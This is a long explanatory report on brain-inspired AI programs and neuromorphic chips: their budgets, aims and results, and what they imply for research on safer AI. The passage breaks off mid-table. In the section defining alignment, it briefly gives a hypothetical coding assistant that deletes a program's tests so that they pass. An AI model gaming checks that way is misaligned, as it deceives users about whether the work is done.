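# What brain-inspired AI megaprojects teach about choosing among research paths to safer AI

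## What were the brain-inspired AI programs, and what was each one for?

Brain-inspired AI research uses knowledge of nervous systems to build computers or intelligent machines. From 2005 on, governments in Europe, the United States and China, along with a few companies, spent heavily on it and on related brain science. Some teams modelled brain tissue on supercomputers. Others designed chips on principles taken from nerve cells, or mapped the wiring of animal brains in the hope of finding better algorithms. During the same years, scaled deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks with ever more data and computing power, became the main route to capable AI, and it ran on ordinary commercial hardware.

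Several of the brain-inspired programs never set out to build AI, so only some of them can be said to have lost a race to build it. Understanding what each program was for takes a little background on how brains and computers handle signals.

### Neurons, networks and the chips that run them

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and passes signals on through contact points called synapses. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire a spike, which is a brief electrical pulse, while others make it less likely, and stronger synapses have a larger effect. The neuron fires when it receives enough excitation within a short time. Its spikes are all roughly the same size, so a stronger input affects how often and exactly when it fires. Much of learning consists of changes in synaptic strength. Donald Hebb gave the classic account in 1949, proposing that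 when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows more effective.

The artificial neuron began as a caricature of this. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who survey neuroscience and AI together, trace it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated neurons as on-off threshold units wired into logical circuits. A modern artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

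output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

An artificial neural network arranges many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights correspond to synaptic strengths. The units exchange continuous numbers, so the network leaves out spikes and their timing, which a spiking neural network includes.

The weights usually start out random, and training finds useful values for them. The standard method relies on backpropagation. The network produces an answer, a formula scores the error, and the algorithm works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

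new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

A single unit with one input of 2, a weight of 0.5, and neither f nor b has an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4 and the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.3, the output rises to 2.6, and the error falls to 0.16. Training a large model means doing this repeatedly for billions of weights on enormous amounts of data.

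Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on big blocks of numbers. Chipmakers designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to draw images for video games, which requires the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and the design also suits neural networks very well. But a GPU uses energy to move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. A neuromorphic chip follows the brain's layout more closely. It usually keeps memory beside computation, and it often has spiking units that work only when a signal arrives. DARPA, the US military's research agency, attributed the brain's low power consumption to this sparse use of hardware in time and space.

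### Simulating a brain, emulating one, and borrowing from one

People use "simulation" and "emulation" loosely, but the difference affects what a brain model could deliver. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

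Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

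Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. A modeller can treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its input and fires at a threshold, or can track the ion channels in its membrane, and nobody yet knows which details a faithful emulation needs. An emulation also needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Whole brain emulation, in which the model covers the entire brain, remains a research goal.

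Borrowing a single idea from the brain is far less demanding. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system processes images in a hierarchy of stages, and their work later inspired convolutional networks, which became a standard tool for image recognition. "Brain-like AI" can mean AI that copies the brain's architecture, a learning rule or a reward system, and evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the other two.

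### The programs and what they cost

The oldest of the nine main programs is Blue Brain, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Its stated aim was to build detailed digital reconstructions and simulations of the mouse brain, as a new way of doing neuroscience alongside experiment and theory. According to its closing account, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the project ended with detailed models of most parts of the mouse brain and simplified models of the lesser-known areas. Blue Brain doesn't fit neatly into either of the two definitions above, because it modelled internal mechanisms in great detail but used averages over many measurements rather than copying a particular mouse's brain.

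Markram also launched the much larger Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose as one of its first two "flagship" research programs. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) gives its funding as €607 million "including partner contributions". Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the EU contributed €406 million and that the project had expected €1 billion at the start. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024), a review for the European Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, describes the full €607 million as "EU funding", but this is probably a slip, since the other two accounts are consistent with each other.

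SyNAPSE, DARPA's neuromorphic chip program, was much smaller. DARPA's budget book for Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), lists $17.0 million spent on it in fiscal year 2010. The 2012 edition lists $23.7 million for 2011, a planned $29.6 million for 2012 and a request for $24.0 million for 2013. These figures total about $94 million over four years. The full cost was presumably higher, since the program began in 2008 and produced its best-known chip in 2014.

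The US BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013, is much larger than both. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* puts the National Institutes of Health's part at $620 million in fiscal 2022 and $680 million in 2023, before it fell to $402 million and then $321 million. The initiative therefore received about as much in its peak year as the Human Brain Project did in ten years. Congress raised the figure to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), but $195 million of that came from a special fund that expires with that fiscal year. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million to close the gap.

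Budgets for the remaining programs are much less certain. For example, the $100 million often cited for MICrONS, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, comes from press reports.

| Program | Dates | Funder | Budget | Stated goal | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | 2005–2024 | Swiss federal government | No confirmed total | Detailed reconstruction and simulation of the mouse brain | Ended; a non-profit foundation offers simulation tools to researchers |
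| SyNAPSE | From 2008 | DARPA | About $94 million for fiscal 2010–2013, partly planned sums | Low-power neuromorphic computers at biological scale | IBM chip in 2014 with one million electronic neurons |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | EU and partner institutions | €607 million, of which €406 million from the EU | Shared computing infrastructure for brain research; ultimately, to emulate the brain's computational capabilities | Ended; left EBRAINS, an open research platform |
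| BRAIN Initiative | From 2013 | US government, chiefly through NIH | $680 million at its peak in 2023; $429 million in 2026 (NIH part) | New tools for observing and understanding the brain in action | Continuing, with its supplementary fund at an end |
| MICrONS | From 2016 | IARPA | No confirmed total | Better machine learning from the study of cortical circuits | Map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex |
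| China Brain Project | 2016–2030 | Chinese government | No confirmed total | Explain cognition, treat brain disease, develop brain-inspired AI | Continuing |
| SpiNNaker | From the mid-2000s | UK research council, later the EU | Partly inside the Human Brain Project's | Run large spiking networks in real time on many small processors | Open service for researchers; second generation |
| BrainScaleS | From 2011 | EU | Partly inside the Human Brain Project's | Reproduce neurons in analogue circuits, faster than real time | Open service for researchers; second generation |
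| Loihi | From 2017 | Intel | Not disclosed | Research chip for efficient spiking computation and learning | Second-generation research chip in 2021 |

### Four different aims

The programs in the table had four aims between them. The first was to understand the brain, which was the main purpose of Blue Brain and the BRAIN Initiative. Both were neuroscience programs, so a finished model or a better recording method counted as success whether or not it led to any AI. The second was to treat disease, which the BRAIN Initiative, the Human Brain Project and the China Brain Project all named as a goal. The Human Brain Project came closest to clinical use with the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model built from an individual patient's brain data to help surgeons find the tissue where seizures start. It was in a clinical trial when Pipa and colleagues wrote their assessment.

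The third aim is to build efficient computers. SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and Loihi had this aim, though neuroscientists also used the first two to run brain models. The fourth is to build intelligent machines. MICrONS's full name, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, reflects this aim, and China's planners included brain-inspired AI in their program from the beginning.

Two programs are hard to sort by aim. One is SyNAPSE, which DARPA described to engineers as a project for low-power computers that would scale to biological levels. In its budget book for Congress, DARPA described electronics for autonomous robots that would take over dangerous work from people and "revolutionize warfare". One contractor, HRL Laboratories, described machines that would learn on their own from changes in their surroundings, in *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA's SyNAPSE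 Programs*. SyNAPSE therefore belongs under the third aim or the fourth, depending on which of DARPA's statements one takes as the goal.

The Human Brain Project falls under all four. Its aims in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, include insight into the brain, new computing technologies, treatment of brain disorders, and emulating the brain's computational capabilities. The project narrowed its aims after a public dispute in its first years, and by the end its assessors described its specific objective as a research infrastructure. It did well on that objective, and its infrastructure, EBRAINS, had about 8,500 returning users when the project closed. It did not come close to emulating the brain's computational capabilities, and Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the human brain "is still not fully understood".

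"Fell behind" therefore applies only to the third and fourth aims. Deep learning never competed with the first two, and it is now one of the tools used to pursue them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. They attribute the drop to faster electron microscopes and AI-driven image analysis.

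Under the third aim, a chip's engineering results should be judged separately from its effect on the market. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reported that the IBM chip used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on pattern-recognition benchmarks and drew less than 100 milliwatts. The chip had a million electronic neurons, as DARPA had planned, but its 256 million synapses were about a fortieth of the 10 billion planned for a hardware system of that size. This was still a respectable engineering result, but neuromorphic chips fell behind as hardware for training and running leading AI models. The gap is clearer under the fourth aim, since none of the nine programs produced an AI system to rival those of scaled deep learning.

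### What "safer AI" means, and why a funder would look at this history

"Safer AI" here means AI systems that are aligned, robust and interpretable. An aligned system does what people intend. A coding assistant that is told to make a program pass its tests, and deletes the tests, is not doing what the user intended. A robust system holds up under unusual, corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs. For example, a robust vision system still reads a road sign correctly when someone has put stickers on it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a system arrives at its outputs, either because its builders designed it that way or because analysts worked it out after training. A system can have one of these properties without the others, so a robust system may reliably pursue the wrong goal. An interpretable system may also perform its task badly.

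None of the nine programs was an AI safety program, but some safety proposals share their premise that it is worth developing an alternative to the leading kind of AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list, among the motives for brain emulation, the hope that AI whose "native architecture mirrors our own" would be easier to align with human values. Other researchers propose models that are interpretable by design. In each case, a funder has to decide whether to pay for years of work on the alternative while mainstream AI keeps improving.

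The brain-inspired programs are among the best-documented cases of that decision, with large budgets, published goals and, for several, a known outcome. They provide little direct evidence about whether a brain-like system would be safe, because none produced a system capable enough to test the question. They provide much more evidence about whether an alternative can catch up with mainstream AI. That matters most for a replacement path, which is research meant to replace mainstream AI with another kind, because a safer design protects few people if the most capable and widely used systems are built some other way. An add-on path, whose results are built into or added onto mainstream models, does not have to catch up.

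## Why did detailed brain simulation not lead to intelligent machines?

Researchers at Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project first expected that a detailed enough model of brain tissue would behave like brain tissue. Blue Brain's best-known model did so to a fair degree. But it didn't solve problems, just as a slice of cortex in a dish doesn't, and no step in the method pushed it towards useful behaviour.

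### How Blue Brain rebuilt a piece of rat cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a digital reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the area that processes touch from the hind legs. The reconstruction has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team built it partly from measurements and used rules to infer the rest.

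The researchers first recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Only 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off some branches, so the team used software to repair the damage and then make varied copies of each cell by altering branch angles and lengths. Published figures for the density of neurons differed by a factor of two, so the team counted neurons itself. It then used these counts to fill a virtual block with cells of 55 shapes.

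Nobody had measured which of these neurons connected to which, so an algorithm inferred the wiring. It first marked every place where one cell's axon, or output fibre, passed close to another cell's dendrite, or input branch, about 638 million in all. It then kept about 6 per cent of them, using rules that made the number and spacing of synapses consistent with measurements.

Next, the team gave each neuron a set of equations. These go back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 worked out how a squid's nerve fibre produces a spike. The modeller divides the neuron into short sections and calculates the voltage V across the membrane of each one:

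C × dV/dt = I − g₁(V − E₁) − g₂(V − E₂) − …

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from synapses, neighbouring sections or an electrode. Each remaining term represents one kind of ion channel, a pore that lets certain charged particles through. The conductance g is how easily current passes through those channels at a given moment, and E is the voltage at which that current stops. Many channels open and close as the voltage changes, which produces a spike.

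The equations don't specify how many channels of each kind a cell has. To estimate this, the team used electrodes to feed current into more than 3,900 real neurons and recorded their responses. An optimisation program then varied the densities of 13 kinds of channel until a model neuron's spikes resembled the recorded ones in features such as height, width and frequency. The researchers tested the fitted models on other stimuli and kept the roughly 40 per cent whose responses stayed within the range of real cells.

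Data on synapses were much scarcer. The circuit had 1,941 kinds of connection between cell shapes, and nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority. The team filled these gaps with averages for broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. It checked the result against ten kinds of connection that it had not used to set the strengths. The correlation between simulated and recorded responses was 0.6, a moderate fit.

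Finally, the team enlarged the block into a virtual slice of about 140,000 neurons, ran it on a supercomputer and compared it with real tissue. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in a fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level, the virtual slice produced waves of synchronised bursts about once a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium to the level in a living brain, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. They then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. They had not tuned the network to get this result, so it is good evidence that the model captured how cortical tissue moves between the two states.

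### Why the circuit performed no task

The team estimated that neurons inside the block form only about 20 per cent of the synapses there. Fibres from elsewhere in the brain form the other 147 million, and the model left those fibres out. The researchers instead held the cells near their firing threshold with a steady current, and in some runs they added pulses from simulated fibres of the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. The circuit therefore had very little information to process and no body through which its activity could have any effect.

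A body and richer input would not have been enough, because of what the team was optimising for. Training pushes a neural network towards better answers. Blue Brain's method also involved a good deal of optimisation, but its score was a model neuron's distance from recorded neurons. For each feature, this was

z = (value in the model − average in real neurons) / standard deviation in real neurons

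Suppose spikes in one type of cell have an average height of 70 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 5. A model neuron with 75-millivolt spikes has a z-score of 1 for that feature, and an ideal one has a z-score of 0. A network made entirely of ideal neurons might still respond the same way to every touch, and its scores would be just as good as those of a network that could tell touches apart.

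The best argument for detailed brain simulation is that evolution and experience have already tuned the brain, so an exact enough copy would have its abilities without training. This is a reasonable argument for whole brain emulation, but it applies only to a copy of an individual brain. Blue Brain's team instead pooled cells from many animals and used a partly random process to place them and choose their connections.

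It built 42 versions of the circuit in this way, and all of them could switch between synchronised and irregular firing. Markram and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the finding was robust. It also means that the switch doesn't depend on exactly which neurons connect to which. A rat's learned skills presumably do, since learning changes particular synapses. A circuit that is only statistically correct would therefore probably lack those skills.

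Researchers in the Human Brain Project knew about this difficulty. *Feeding the human brain model* (Tiesinga, Bakker and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the evidence on Peters' rule, which predicts possible synapses from how close axons and dendrites come to each other. The rule predicts the average number and location of synapses well, but it fails for individual cells. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, real synapses are spaced differently along individual branches than the rule predicts. Blue Brain's pruning rules are more elaborate, but they still discard near-contacts partly at random.

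### Many models fit the same recordings

More measurements would help, but a recording often fits several different models. A neuron with only two kinds of channel is enough to show this. At rest its voltage has stopped changing, so with no incoming current the equation above becomes

V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

If E₁ is −90 millivolts and E₂ is +50, a cell with conductances of 4 and 1 nanosiemens rests at −62 millivolts. A cell with conductances of 8 and 2 also rests at −62, so a recording at rest can't distinguish the two. But as long as the conductances stay fixed, an incoming current of 50 picoamperes raises the voltage by 10 millivolts in the first cell and by only 5 in the second, so the first might fire when the second does not.

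Experimenters can settle the matter in a single cell by injecting current, as the Blue Brain team did. This is harder in a network, where a mismatch could have more causes. In the 2015 model, for example, signals between pairs of neurons were at first weaker than in recordings. Either more synapses per connection or stronger synapses could have fixed this. The team had already checked the number and position of the synapses, so it concluded that the published strengths were too low and raised them about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. This was a sensible choice because other studies had also suggested that the strengths were too low, but the recordings alone were not enough to determine it.

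Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), in *The scientific case for brain simulations*, expect this to be normal. They write that if modellers compete to reproduce the same recordings, whole classes of similar models will generally do equally well, and further experiments will gradually narrow them down. Neuroscientists also disagree about what a model should reproduce. Some would want the exact timing of each cell's spikes, while others would accept the average firing rate of a population.

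A complete wiring diagram narrows the choice but doesn't settle it either. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Almost four decades later, Zanichelli and colleagues still called inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but very little of their chemistry, including which receptors and ion channels they have. *In Silico*, an article on proposals for large-scale brain research, adds gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how circuits respond) to the list of missing properties. A model with the wiring but without these properties "may also be severely limited".

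Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend switching chosen neurons on or off and recording what happens in the others. These experiments would show how a network responds to controlled changes, as injecting current does for a single cell.

### What MICrONS delivered

MICrONS, which IARPA funded in the hope of improving machine learning, addressed part of this problem by recording activity and wiring in the same animal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the main dataset, which covers the wiring of a cubic millimetre of tissue and the activity of many of its neurons. Francis Crick had given almost exactly this kind of data in 1979 as an example of what it was no use asking for.

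The experiment began with a mouse on a treadmill, its head held still, watching clips from films and sports videos. A microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from about 76,000 excitatory neurons over 14 sessions. Staff at the Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the brain tissue into nearly 28,000 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. They watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several sections in a row could have ruined the map. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the sections. At Princeton, software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and people then corrected the tracing for some of the neurons.

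The program succeeded as neuroscience. One of its first findings was that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and this holds across layers of the cortex and across visual areas. Other studies used the data to identify cell types by their connections and to work out how neurons combine information from different parts of the visual field. But Bae and colleagues list no learning algorithm among the findings, and there is no sign that any learning algorithm in common use came from the program.

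MICrONS has so far gained more from machine learning than it has contributed to the field. Convolutional networks traced the neurons in the images. A related study, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describes an artificial network that researchers trained on the mouse's responses to natural videos and then used to relate each neuron's function to its anatomy.

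The data were also not ideal for finding a learning rule, which describes how synapses change with experience. The map shows synapses at a single moment, and the mouse had been watching videos rather than learning a task. The dataset is public, so researchers may still get a useful idea from it.

### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress in five species in September 2025. Their findings show a wide gap between small animals and mammals.

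| Species | Wiring | Recorded activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete connectomes | About 50% of neurons | Simulated worms with bodies reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete connectomes of the adult brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Models reproduce part of eye-movement control and swimming in response to moving surroundings |
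| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons in the cortex | Detailed cortical circuits with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Very small areas, in patients | Highly simplified simulations near the scale of a whole brain |

The fruit fly results are the most encouraging for emulation. They show that a connectome can support correct predictions about some circuits even when much of the chemistry is missing. They have not yet produced a simulated fly that learns and copes with new situations. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of all five species on ten criteria, none scored highly on all ten.

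The human brain simulations are feasibility tests, in which researchers ran enormous numbers of simplified neurons on clusters of GPUs. They are evidence that computing power is no longer the main obstacle and that size alone does not produce a mind. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple neuron models need about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single modern GPU can manage. The model would also need fast links between chips and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one GPU has. These engineering problems are manageable, but finding the right parameter values is much harder because very few datasets combine brain structure and activity from the same individual.

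### What a complete wiring diagram would cost

The fall in cost from about $16,500 to about $100 per neuron, a factor of 165, makes it tempting to work out the price of a larger brain. A mouse has some 70 million neurons:

70 million × $100 = $7 billion

This is roughly ten times the budget of the Human Brain Project. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons:

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

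The price would have to fall to about 8 cents per neuron for a human connectome to cost as little as the mouse connectome in this calculation.

Both totals could be far too low. The $100 figure comes from zebrafish larvae, and mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches, so people need longer to find and correct the software's mistakes. Storage is another expense, because images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and a human brain would need at least 2,000 times as much. The money would buy only a map of the wiring, without most of the chemistry or any recordings of activity.

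The totals could also be far too high, since they assume the price stays at $100 and it is still falling. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods make at least ten times fewer of the most important tracing errors than earlier ones, and that new compression methods shrink the data by up to 128 times. Another technique, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue enough for synapses to be visible under light microscopes. It also preserves some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses, and can label neurons with molecular barcodes so that software can match up broken fragments.

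Cheaper maps of the brain's structure would still not show how it functions. Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping a whole mammalian brain is difficult but possible, because the tissue is dead and the work can take as long as necessary. But physical limits will probably prevent scientists from recording every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future. The team proposes learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure nearly everything, and using the results to fill in the missing parameters for larger brains. Nobody has shown that the relationship between structure and function in a fish also holds in a mouse.

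### Simulation as a scientific instrument

Einevoll and colleagues, who all took part in the Human Brain Project, defend simulation on different grounds. They distinguish a model, which is a particular set of equations and parameters, from a simulator, the software that runs it. They compare the simulator to calculus, which Newton needed to work out what his law of gravitation implied for the orbits of the planets. If the predictions had been wrong, he could have dropped the law and kept the calculus. Similarly, they argue, neuroscientists need simulators to find out what any theory of a brain network predicts, and the simulator remains useful when the theory fails.

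On this view, the project's early network models were only "plausible skeleton models" for others to improve. Einevoll and colleagues also argue that more detail doesn't always make a model more realistic, since very simple model neurons can reproduce recorded spikes extremely well. More modestly, researchers can use simulations to test their methods of data analysis, by generating artificial recordings from a network whose every connection they know and checking whether the methods recover the right answer.

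This is a convincing case for tools such as NEURON and NEST, two simulators that developers have maintained for more than 25 years, but it concerns neuroscience, not AI. It also sets a lower bar than the Human Brain Project's stated hope of emulating the brain's computational capabilities, because a simulator can be an excellent instrument even if no model run on it does anything intelligent.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient shows how such an instrument can help with a narrow question. About 40 per cent of people who have surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy still have seizures afterwards, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, often because the tissue where the seizures begin is hard to locate. Surgeons' best test is to place electrodes inside the brain, but the review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* notes that electrodes sample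 only the tissue they reach.

The model is meant to help with the rest. Its developers build a network of brain regions from a patient's scans and use equations for each region's average activity, without simulating individual neurons. They then adjust the regions' excitability until the simulated seizures resemble the recorded ones. Medical Device Network reports that most of this work took place within the Human Brain Project. So the project's most promising medical result came from a much coarser model than Blue Brain's.

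Researchers gathered early evidence from patients who had already had surgery, comparing the regions the model identified as sources of seizures with those surgeons had removed. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that, among patients who still had seizures, about 41 per cent of the regions the model identified lay outside the removed tissue, a larger share than in the other patients. This would be expected if surgeons had missed some of the tissue causing the seizures. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody removed the remaining regions to see whether the seizures stopped.

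EPINOV, a French trial planned for 356 patients, is a proper test of the model. According to its registry entry on trials.co, the trial began in 2019 and includes a comparison group whose doctors do not see the model's results. The main measure is whether patients are free of seizures, without disabling side effects, a year after surgery. The Institute of Systems Neuroscience in Marseille, where Viktor Jirsa's team developed the model, puts the wider project's public funding at about €5.3 million.

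The trial has no published outcome yet. EBRAINS said at a 2025 meeting that it expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. Speakers there presented two cases, and in one, simulation results suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures. This is encouraging, but it is a simulated result, and Jirsa, who moderated the session, is also EBRAINS's chief science officer. Even if the trial succeeds, VB-Tech, the company developing a commercial version, will have to carry out further clinical tests before hospitals can use it routinely.

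## Why did neuromorphic chips not displace GPUs?

Neuromorphic engineers took on a narrower task than the brain simulators and often succeeded at it. Several of their chips use far less energy than a GPU when running small networks that handle one input at a time. But the leading AI models grew into very large networks that serve many users at once. These networks need far more memory than a neuromorphic chip has, and they depend on a training method that works badly with spikes, the brief signals neuromorphic chips use.

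### How a spiking neuron computes

The usual neuron model on these chips is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes raise its voltage, which leaks away a little at every time step. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and the voltage drops back to zero.

Suppose a neuron keeps 0.9 of its voltage from one step to the next, receives an input of 0.3 at each step, and fires at 1.0:

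- Step 1: 0.3
- Step 2: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57
- Step 3: 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.3 = 0.813
- Step 4: 0.9 × 0.813 + 0.3 = 1.03, so the neuron fires

It then starts again from zero, and a steady input of 0.3 produces one spike every four steps. With an input of 0.09, the voltage rises towards 0.9, where the leak cancels the input, and the neuron never fires. A silent neuron sends nothing to the neurons after it, so that part of the chip has less work to do, and most of the hoped-for energy savings depend on this.

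### Why spikes are hard to train

Backpropagation relies on calculating how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. For the neuron above, the output usually doesn't change at all. Any steady input between about 0.291 and 0.369 makes it fire at every fourth step, so a weight change that raises the input from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect on the output. The slope is zero, which gives no indication of which way to move the weight. At the edges of that range, the output jumps and the slope is infinite, so backpropagation can't use it either.

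Most researchers get round this with a surrogate gradient, a method that Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, introduce step by step. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes when it runs. But when the training program works backwards through the layers, it pretends that the spike has a smooth slope. IBM's engineers used

slope ≈ max(0, 1 − |r|)

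where r is the distance of the neuron's input from its threshold. A neuron just below the threshold, at r = −0.2, has a true slope of 0 and a surrogate slope of 0.8, so the error signal can pass through it. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* adds a limitation: the 2021 guide notes that a weight still changes only if there is some spiking activity.

The method works well in practice, and theorists have partly explained why. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that the invented slope has a sound basis if neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises with their voltage. It also shows that surrogate gradients are generally not the slopes of any error function, so training with them is not strictly gradient descent.

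A bigger practical problem is that a spiking network runs over many time steps and backpropagation has to work back through all of them. This takes much more time and memory than training an ordinary network of the same size. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021), a survey by Intel's own team, reports that direct training is highly effective for small networks but difficult for large ones, where errors from the surrogate also build up.

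The alternative is to train an ordinary network and convert it afterwards, replacing each continuous number with a firing rate. On standard image tasks this loses almost no accuracy. But running the converted network takes time, because a firing rate becomes precise only after many steps. If the number of spikes alone encodes the value, 15 steps can represent 16 values, as many as a 4-bit number. Matching an 8-bit number takes 255 steps.

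With both methods, engineers normally train the network on conventional processors and then move it to the neuromorphic chip. So even if a neuromorphic chip had been very successful, engineers would still have used GPUs for training.

### Four designs

IBM built TrueNorth for DARPA's SyNAPSE program. The chip had 4,096 small cores, each with 256 neurons, 256 input lines and a grid of synapses joining them, so the memory sat where the chip used it. Dharmendra Modha, who led the project at IBM, gives its power consumption as 70 milliwatts in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014). TrueNorth recognised images and sounds well on very little power, but it was rigid. A neuron could send its spikes to only one core, each synapse was either on or off, with a strength from a table of four values, and the chip normally ran at 1,000 steps a second.

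SpiNNaker is more flexible because it simulates neurons in software. Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester built it from large numbers of ARM processors. It runs in real time, in steps of one millisecond, which makes it suitable for controlling robots.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's but change about 10,000 times faster. It can simulate a day of brain activity in under nine seconds, which is useful for studying slow processes such as learning. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) gives 512 neurons and 114,688 synapses per chip, with 384 chips on a silicon wafer. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) puts the total for a wafer at 196,608 neurons and about 43 million synapses. Pipa and colleagues give the single-chip figures, 512 neurons and 115,000 synapses, for a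 module built around a whole wafer.

Analogue circuits vary from one to the next, and on a wafer of this size some always fail, so the BrainScaleS engineers had to design for faults. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes how they assembled and tested a wafer, then ran what was at the time the largest spiking network on analogue hardware with individual synapses.

Intel's Loihi is a digital chip with about 131,000 neurons. Its special strength is on-chip learning, which users control by programming rules that change synapses as spikes arrive. In one demonstration, a network that recognised hand gestures learned new ones in real time by adjusting its last layer. In another, a robot arm's controller adapted when the arm picked up something heavy.

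Davies and colleagues write that SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS have struggled to prove useful as practical tools for neuroscience, and that few if any published TrueNorth results beat the best conventional hardware of the time. As Intel researchers, they were hardly neutral judges of IBM's TrueNorth, but they were almost as frank about Intel's own chip, Loihi. They found "modest if any benefit" from running conventional feedforward networks on Loihi, but large gains on networks that use feedback, timing and sparse activity.

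### What the energy comparisons compare

Published comparisons range from a very large advantage for spiking networks to a small disadvantage, depending on the task and what they are compared with. In the table below, the results for the first Loihi chip come from Davies and colleagues, and the Loihi 2 result comes from *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). The last row comes from *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Several results use the energy-delay product, the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes.

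| Task | Spiking system | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
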